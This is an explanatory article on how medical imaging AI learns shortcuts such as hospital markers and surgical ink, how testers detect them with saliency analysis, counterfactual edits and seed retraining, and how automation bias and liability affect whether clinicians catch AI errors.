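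The software divides every saliency map into regions, ranks the regions by importance and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then calculates how closely the tested model's ranking matches the sex model's, after controlling for the balanced effusion model's ranking. This partial correlation is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

In the most skewed training data, 4,975 of 5,000 images with an effusion were of women, and 4,975 of 5,000 without one were of men. With these data, the partial correlation was 0.91 for one type of network and 0.79 for another, and it fell towards zero as the researchers made the data more balanced. The result of a simple comparison between the tested model and the sex model hardly changed, so the balanced model was essential to the method.

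The experiment also supports the distinction between encoding a characteristic and using it. A simple classifier could predict sex from the first network's internal representation about equally well after skewed training (AUC 0.92) and balanced training (AUC 0.91), although the skewed model did much worse on its weakest group of patients.

OSCAR cannot explain a single missed fracture, because it averages over a whole dataset. It also requires a named characteristic, a balanced training set and images in which the anatomy is in roughly the same place. Identifying the regions involved did not lead to an effective repair. Reducing their influence raised accuracy in the weakest group from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network but lowered it from 34.6% to 33.4% for the other. Signs of sex may be spread too widely over a chest X-ray for this approach to work.

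### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image gives more direct evidence about a single prediction. The tester changes one feature of the image, leaves the rest alone and runs the model again. If x is the original image and x′ the edited one, the edit changes the model's score by f(x′) − f(x). These scores for a pneumothorax model are invented.

| Version of the same X-ray | Score |
|---|---|
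| Original, with a collapsed lung and a chest drain | 0.95 |
| Drain removed | 0.35 |
| Lung restored to normal, drain kept | 0.90 |
| Unrelated patch of the same size altered | 0.94 |

Removing the drain lowers the score by 0.60, while removing the disease lowers it by only 0.05, so this model relies mostly on the drain in this image. The last row is a control, because any change to an image may alter a model's score. DeGrave and colleagues used such a control when they swapped the left–right markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

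A marker is easy to copy from one X-ray to another. Removing a drain is harder, because the tester has to fill the gap with plausible lung tissue. Adding signs of a disease usually requires a generative model, which adds random noise to the X-ray and then removes the noise step by step, guided by a written prompt such as "pleural effusion".

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used such a tool to add findings to chest X-rays that had none. Every diagnostic model they tested also raised its scores for findings that the tool had not been told to add. One model, ElixrB, raised its scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs (oedema) by 58 to 75 percentile points, meaning that an X-ray moved up that far in the ranking of scores. Ark+ was the least affected model overall, but it still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 points when the tool added a lung mass.

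Cooke and colleagues interpret this as shortcut learning, in which one disease serves as a sign of another. The edits themselves could explain part of it. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. But for most of the added findings, they saw an unrequested enlarged heart in 35–50% of the images, and for oedema they saw one in 92%. If the heart in an edited image is larger, a higher score for an enlarged heart is correct.

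The results are medians, which limits this problem. If 40% of the edited images have an enlarged heart and the scores for the rest hardly change, the median will not move much. But using medians does not help with oedema, where nearly all the edited images had an enlarged heart, or with subtle changes that the readers did not notice. Running healthy X-rays through the editing tool with an instruction to add nothing would show how much the editing alone affects the scores. A change in percentile points also doesn't show whether a score crossed the operating point and would have caused a false alarm.

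Training on the edited images provides another kind of evidence. A model trained on both real NIH X-rays and the edited images had a higher AUC than one trained only on the real X-rays for oedema on NIH test images (0.90 versus 0.77) and for hernia on images from PadChest, an external dataset (0.90 versus 0.78). It did slightly worse for lung masses on PadChest (0.83 versus 0.84). It also tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present, a new false pattern it learned because each edited image in its training data had only one added finding.

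### Predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays

A control outcome tests whether a model's high accuracy is evidence that it has found something medical in an image. Researchers ask the model to predict something that the image should not show. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes a 2024 study in which Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans.

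ZME Science reports an accuracy of 73% for predicting whether patients avoided beer and 63% for beans. If these figures are accuracies, they mean little without the share of patients who avoided each item, because a model that gave everyone the more common answer could score well above 50%. The networks could also identify the patient's sex (98.7%), the clinic (98.2%) and the patient's race (92.1%), which suggests they might have used this information to predict who avoided beer or beans.

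Suppose half the patients are women, and 60% of women and 25% of men avoid beer. A network that recognises only sex could answer "avoids beer" for every woman and "drinks beer" for every man. It would be right for 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 75% = 67.5% of patients. If it gave everyone the same answer, it would be right for at most 57.5%.

The predictions may therefore have been based on real information in the images. Sex affects the shape of the knee and may be linked to beer drinking in the population. It would be a mistake to conclude that drinking beer changes the knee. Saliency maps would not have prevented this mistake, since *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the prediction about beans also came with spurious maps.

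To investigate a missed fracture, developers could train the same type of network on the same X-rays to predict the referring department or the day of the week. Success would show that the images contain such cues, but not that the fracture model uses them, because a model can encode information such as age without using it. Hill told Dartmouth Health that when the team prevented a network from learning one such cue, it learned another that it had ignored before. A model that stays accurate after developers remove one suspected cue may therefore be relying on another cue rather than on signs of disease.

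### Retraining with different random seeds

Training a network involves random choices, such as the initial values of some of its weights. A number called the seed determines these choices, so changing it produces another version of the model from the same data and method. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training method underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

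A small example shows how this happens. Let a be 1 if the bone is broken and m be 1 if the X-ray has an emergency-department marker. In the training data, every fracture has a marker and no healthy hip does. The model calculates

score = w₁a + w₂m

Any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. One seed might give the fracture a weight of 0.9 and the marker 0.1, and another might give them 0.2 and 0.8. Both copies are always right on test data from the same hospital. For a fracture without a marker, the first copy gives a score of 0.9 and the second 0.2, so only the second misses it.

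D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the most accurate model for the training data has to use the spurious feature. Surgical ink is such a feature, because the surgeon who drew it may have known things that the image does not show. A structural failure should produce the same defect in every copy of the model, so if the copies differ, the method is underspecified.

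An error that only some copies make may therefore not come from a stable rule in the data, but it can still come from a shortcut. In the example, the second copy misses the fracture because, unlike the first, it relies on the marker. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found that models differing only in their random seed can learn different shortcuts.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how common such disagreements are. For each of 20 combinations of medical dataset and network type, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. At least one copy disagreed with the others on 1.2% of images in one set of blood-cell models and on 50% in one set of breast-ultrasound models. Because one differing prediction was enough to count an image, most of these images may still have had a clear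 majority prediction. Varying more than the last layer might have produced more disagreement.

The researchers describe almost all the copies as statistically indistinguishable, but that depends on the test. With one network type, the best copy made 15 errors on the breast-ultrasound test set, which had only 156 images. By the researchers' main method, another copy would have needed 34 errors to count as worse. Under a stricter test, which compares two copies image by image, 41% of the other copies were indistinguishable from the best one. This comparison probably exaggerates the differences, because the best of 50 copies is ahead partly by luck.

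Lockfisch and colleagues cite a mathematical result that estimates how often an error should recur. If the copies' predicted probabilities are accurate, two copies should disagree about as often as each is wrong. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, let e be the error rate and b the share of patients on whom both copies are wrong. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, so

2(e − b) = e, which gives b = e/2

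On average, about half of one copy's errors should then be absent from another, but on chest X-rays all the copies gave some of the same wrong answers. Such shared errors point to a cause in the data or the training method. That cause may be a shortcut, but it may also be mislabelled images or too few examples.

### Whether warnings catch errors on ordinary images

One kind of warning software measures how far an image is from the training images and alerts staff that the result may be wrong if the distance is too great. This can stop an unsuitable image, such as an abdominal X-ray sent to a chest model. It is less likely to help with an ordinary case, such as a fracture without the usual marker, because the image may closely resemble many in the training data. Halimi and colleagues found in 2026 that even images with very unusual profiles were not consistently the ones that models got wrong.

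Intermediate scores can also serve as a warning. In the hip-fracture study by Christensen and colleagues, two of seven potential misses fell into the "doubt" category, while the other five fractures received a confident "no".

The Royal College examination study by Shelmerdine and colleagues is more relevant to obvious errors. On the X-rays that almost all the radiologists had read correctly, the only errors the software labelled as doubtful were false alarms. When the software misses a fracture, there is no finding to label, so these labels could not warn of the four misses.

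Disagreement between copies of a model can be a third warning sign. Lockfisch and colleagues combined up to ten copies and withheld the result unless all of them agreed. This generally made the remaining results more accurate and consistent, but it cannot catch an error that every copy makes, and some of these errors remained in their chest X-ray test. If a shortcut is strong enough that every copy learns it, their agreement could make the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

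Requiring ten copies to agree also gives people more cases to review. If each copy independently has a 90% chance of finding a particular fracture, all ten will find it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Otherwise, the copies will almost always disagree, and the case will go to a person. Real copies make many of the same errors, so they will agree more often than this calculation suggests. Lockfisch and colleagues did not identify which images clinicians found easy, so their results do not show what share of obvious errors such a rule would catch.

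### Diagnosing one missed fracture

In this invented case, an inpatient falls on a ward and a portable machine takes an X-ray of her hip. The fracture is plainly displaced, but the detector scores it 0.12, well below the operating point of 0.50. Most fractures in the detector's training data came from the emergency department, where technicians place a round metal marker beside the patient. The first test is the one that takes the least work.

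1. Staff confirm that the software received the correct image, undamaged. Five radiologists then read it among 50 other X-rays without knowing about the case, and all report a fracture. This rules out a file error and makes the miss an obvious error. If the file had been damaged, staff would have repaired it and run the detector again before looking further.

2. Staff run the detector on 100 healthy hips from the same portable machine, and 38 score above 0.12. Lowering the operating point far enough to catch the fracture would therefore cause at least 38 false alarms. If only two had scored higher, a general drop in scores, like the one at Stanford, would have been the likely cause.

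3. A radiologist reviews the detector's other errors. It missed 12 of 30 inpatient fractures (40%) but only 10 of 200 from the emergency department (5%). Something that differs between the departments probably matters, but it could be the marker, the machine or the patients.

4. A saliency map of the missed fracture highlights only the broken bone. Maps of fractures that the detector found in emergency patients also highlight the marker. This makes the marker a suspect but proves nothing, since the maps in the hand X-ray experiment highlighted a tag that the model ignored.

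5. A tester pastes the marker into the missed X-ray, and the score rises from 0.12 to 0.71. Twenty other patches of the same size and brightness produce scores between 0.09 and 0.16. When the tester removes the marker from the 190 emergency fractures that the detector had found, it misses 45 of them. The detector therefore uses the marker as a shortcut, and the missing marker is enough to explain this error.

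6. The developer trains 20 copies with different seeds. Seventeen miss the fracture, and pasting in the marker corrects 16 of these. The training data therefore lead to the shortcut consistently. If only three copies had missed it, the developer could have chosen or combined copies that do not rely on the marker.

7. The developer covers the marker in all the training images, retrains the detector and tests it on 60 new inpatient fractures. It misses nine (15%), compared with 40% before. The repair appears to have helped, but the remaining gap could come from blurred portable images or from another cue that the detector now uses instead.

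A hospital can carry out the first four steps and the edits without the developer's help if it can submit images, see the scores and obtain saliency maps. Only someone with the training data and method can do the last two steps.

If the score in the fifth step had stayed near 0.12 with the marker in place, the missing marker would be an unlikely cause, though another shortcut would still be possible. The tester could then sharpen the image, or edit the bone's outline to remove a misleading curve like the one suspected in Adelaide. If neither edit changed the score much and most of the 20 copies still missed the fracture, the developer could add more fractures of the same shape to the training data, with and without markers. If copies trained on the expanded data then found the fracture, the best explanation would be that the original data had too few examples.

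## Whether clinicians notice the errors

Staff could investigate the missed fracture in that invented case only because somebody had noticed it. In experiments, doctors who were given wrong AI output often accepted it, even when they could probably have found the right answer themselves. These results suggest that clinicians catch obvious errors less reliably than people commonly assume when they argue that the danger lies in shortcuts, which go unseen.

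### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

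| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The supposed AI was right on 28 of the 40 mammograms (70%), so the inexperienced and middle groups would have done better by copying every suggestion. Applying the table's percentages to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions gives an overall accuracy of 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the most experienced.

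The researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging also reports, so the 12 mammograms may have been harder. A wrong rating may also not be an obvious error, because careful radiologists may disagree about neighbouring categories.

A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 compared readers' performance with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the system had missed. The median reader found 71% of these (10 of 14) without AI and 39% (between five and six) with it. A typical reader working alone could therefore see most of the cancers that the system had missed.

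Eye tracking showed that readers fixated slightly less often on these cases when they used the AI (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). These changes may not account for the whole drop. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

Readers were better at resisting false alarms. On 14 healthy cases that the software had marked, their median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it, even though it displayed three prompts. The prompts had scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, which may have reassured the readers. However, sensitivity would also fall and specificity would rise if readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. Comparing the two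 rounds on the 26 cancers that the software had found would help distinguish this from automation bias.

### Clinicians who saw signs of the shortcut

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would notice that a model relied on a shortcut. Their 2020 study had tried to remove an age shortcut from a heart-failure model. This time they left the shortcuts in and showed the models' predictions to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

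The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without AI, then three with predictions from standard models and three with predictions from deliberately biased ones. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a kind of saliency map.

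Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions shown | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased models | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

When clinicians used the biased models, heatmaps improved their accuracy by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may not have helped. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

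For the model that relied on age, the heatmaps highlighted bones outside the lungs, where low density is a sign of age but not of pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice highlighting like this and stop relying on the biased models' predictions.

She attributes the failure to the clinician having to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model. To reject the prediction, a clinician would have to realise that the highlighted bones were irrelevant, and ideally that the model was estimating the patient's age from them. Pneumonia is also a plausible diagnosis for an 80-year-old who is struggling to breathe. A clinician who rejects the prediction still has to work out the right diagnosis after seeing a wrong one. The experiment does not show which of these steps failed.

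Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians accepted diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have. The Nottingham result was the reverse: readers resisted false alarms but missed cancers. False alarms are therefore not always easier to catch than misses.

The study was an online survey, and the participants were not radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better. But specialists may not gain much from heatmaps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%, and that further gain could be due to chance.

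Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when wrong AI advice came with a convincing written explanation. Medical students were more likely to defer to the advice. Experience also protected the radiologists in the mammogram results, but much less.

### Physicians who did not learn from patients' outcomes

A doctor who accepts one wrong output might still notice a pattern after seeing many patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 self-reported physicians recruited online. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and read that an AI system had classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, participants chose whether to give the drug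 and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

The classification was wrong, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. The researchers defined the correct effectiveness rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect.

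| | Share given the drug | Mean effectiveness rating (0–100) | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Experiment 1, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the classification look right. At the average treatment rates, about 0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20% = 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. The gap exists only because the physicians treated more patients in the first group, and it disappears if one compares only the treated patients in each group. Treatment similarly distorted the data from which a pneumonia model learned that asthma was protective.

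The second experiment had no such gap. The physicians in it may have thought a useless drug worked because they looked at how many treated patients recovered without considering untreated patients. Their ratings for the "high sensitivity" group were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. That mistake would not explain why they gave lower ratings for the other group.

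These experiments provide little evidence about AI in particular. No participants received the same labels from a colleague, and in 2025 the team had found a similar effect in the general public without describing the classification as AI-based. Participants' attitudes towards AI made no clear difference. Participants knew nothing else about the patients, so following the label was a reasonable way to start. The error could be detected only from the pattern of results across patients, which makes it more like a hidden shortcut than an obvious error. Doctors may miss such a pattern even with immediate feedback, and feedback in a real hospital is usually slower.

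### What makes an error catchable

For a clinician to catch an error, three things have to happen. The clinician must look at the case independently, the right answer must be visible in what they look at, and they must be able to act on it. The chance of catching an error is therefore

P(looks independently) × P(sees the right answer) × P(overrules the software)

where each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. If the three are 80%, 95% and 90% (invented figures), the result is 68%. An error that 95% of doctors would recognise would still affect the patient's care about one time in three.

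Clinicians who see the software's answer beside an image do not judge the image independently, as the Nottingham readers showed. Vinas and colleagues note that most systems give their recommendation first, but some ask for the user's opinion before revealing it. Asking first takes more time, and a doctor could still abandon a correct opinion after seeing the recommendation. Recording the first opinion and sending disagreements with the software to a second doctor would reduce that risk.

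Whether a clinician can see the right answer depends on the error. If a model misses a displaced fracture, the clinician can still see it on the X-ray. When a model correctly reports melanoma because it detected surgical ink, the report contains no error, so the shortcut goes unnoticed in those cases. The same shortcut also causes false alarms, which a dermatologist can catch like any other error. But the dermatologist sees these strange mistakes one at a time and may never learn that the model is relying on ink.

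None of these experiments used errors that independent readers had already shown to be obvious, so they do not show how often clinicians would miss an obvious error. The mock radiology examinations that Shelmerdine and colleagues used could supply suitable cases, such as the two foot fractures that only the software missed. Showing those X-rays to other radiologists, along with the software's wrong answers, would test this directly.

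In an RSNA article, Dratsch suggests that systems could show the probability of each output, and that hospitals could teach users how a system reaches its results and make sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities may help when the output is uncertain, but it could do harm when the software gives a displaced fracture a very low probability, because the number would make the wrong answer more convincing.

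A human check can also make results worse. Medical Economics cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which combining people with AI improved results on tasks where people were better than AI, but worsened them where AI was better. These results are averages over whole tasks, but obvious errors are by definition cases where the clinician would do better than the software, even if the software is more accurate overall. It is difficult to get clinicians to overrule the software on those cases and not on the ones it gets right.

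### The legal risk of overruling the software

Doctors may hesitate to overrule software if they could be sued for it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented invented malpractice cases to mock jurors. When the radiologist had missed something the AI flagged, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in a case about a brain bleed, and 78.7% did in a case about lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, and they were more lenient towards the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate.

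In both cases the AI was right, so the jurors were not judging a doctor who had correctly overruled a faulty system. Such a doctor would have little reason to fear a lawsuit, but a doctor looking at an alarm does not yet know whether it is false. Dismissing it carries a legal risk and ordering another scan usually does not, so doctors have a reason to accept false alarms. Bernstein calls this a risk of more "defensive medicine". When the AI misses something, the legal incentive could work against patients, because a doctor who agrees with the software that the image is normal may get some legal protection.

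Doctors remain responsible when they follow the software. US law generally still holds physicians liable for negligence when AI is involved, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). In Britain, Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, has warned that doctors could face claims whether they reject a sound output or follow a bad one (Phillips, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, 2026). Product liability law in England and Wales generally does not cover standalone software, which makes it harder to hold the manufacturer responsible.

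In November 2026, the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, decided to campaign for laws that would protect physicians who decline to follow an AI recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The association also wants hospitals and other organisations to be responsible for harmful errors by AI products that they require doctors to use (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). Both are demands rather than existing law. Bernstein's team found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, but Bettelheim questions whether doctors have the time.

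### X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some proposed systems would report normal images automatically, without a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues studied this use for chest X-rays and found that the software's misses were more often critical than the radiologists'. A radiologist would not see the images that the software cleared, and so could not notice a missed finding, however obvious it was.

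The doctor who ordered the X-ray may still notice that something is wrong. If a patient cannot stand after a fall and one leg looks shorter than the other, a report of a normal hip should raise doubts. But this works only when the symptoms clearly contradict the report, and many serious findings on a chest X-ray, such as an early tumour, cause no symptoms. A stricter operating point reduces the total number of misses, but the AI will still miss an obvious finding if it gives that finding a very low score.

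A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the images the software clears. Suppose the software clears 10,000 X-rays a year and ten of them show something that any radiologist would see. If radiologists read 5% of the images, or 500, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 2,600. The hospital should mix the sample with other images so that the radiologists don't know which ones the software cleared, because automation bias could otherwise affect this check too. Sampling can reveal that the software makes such errors, but most of the affected patients would still depend on their own doctor to notice.
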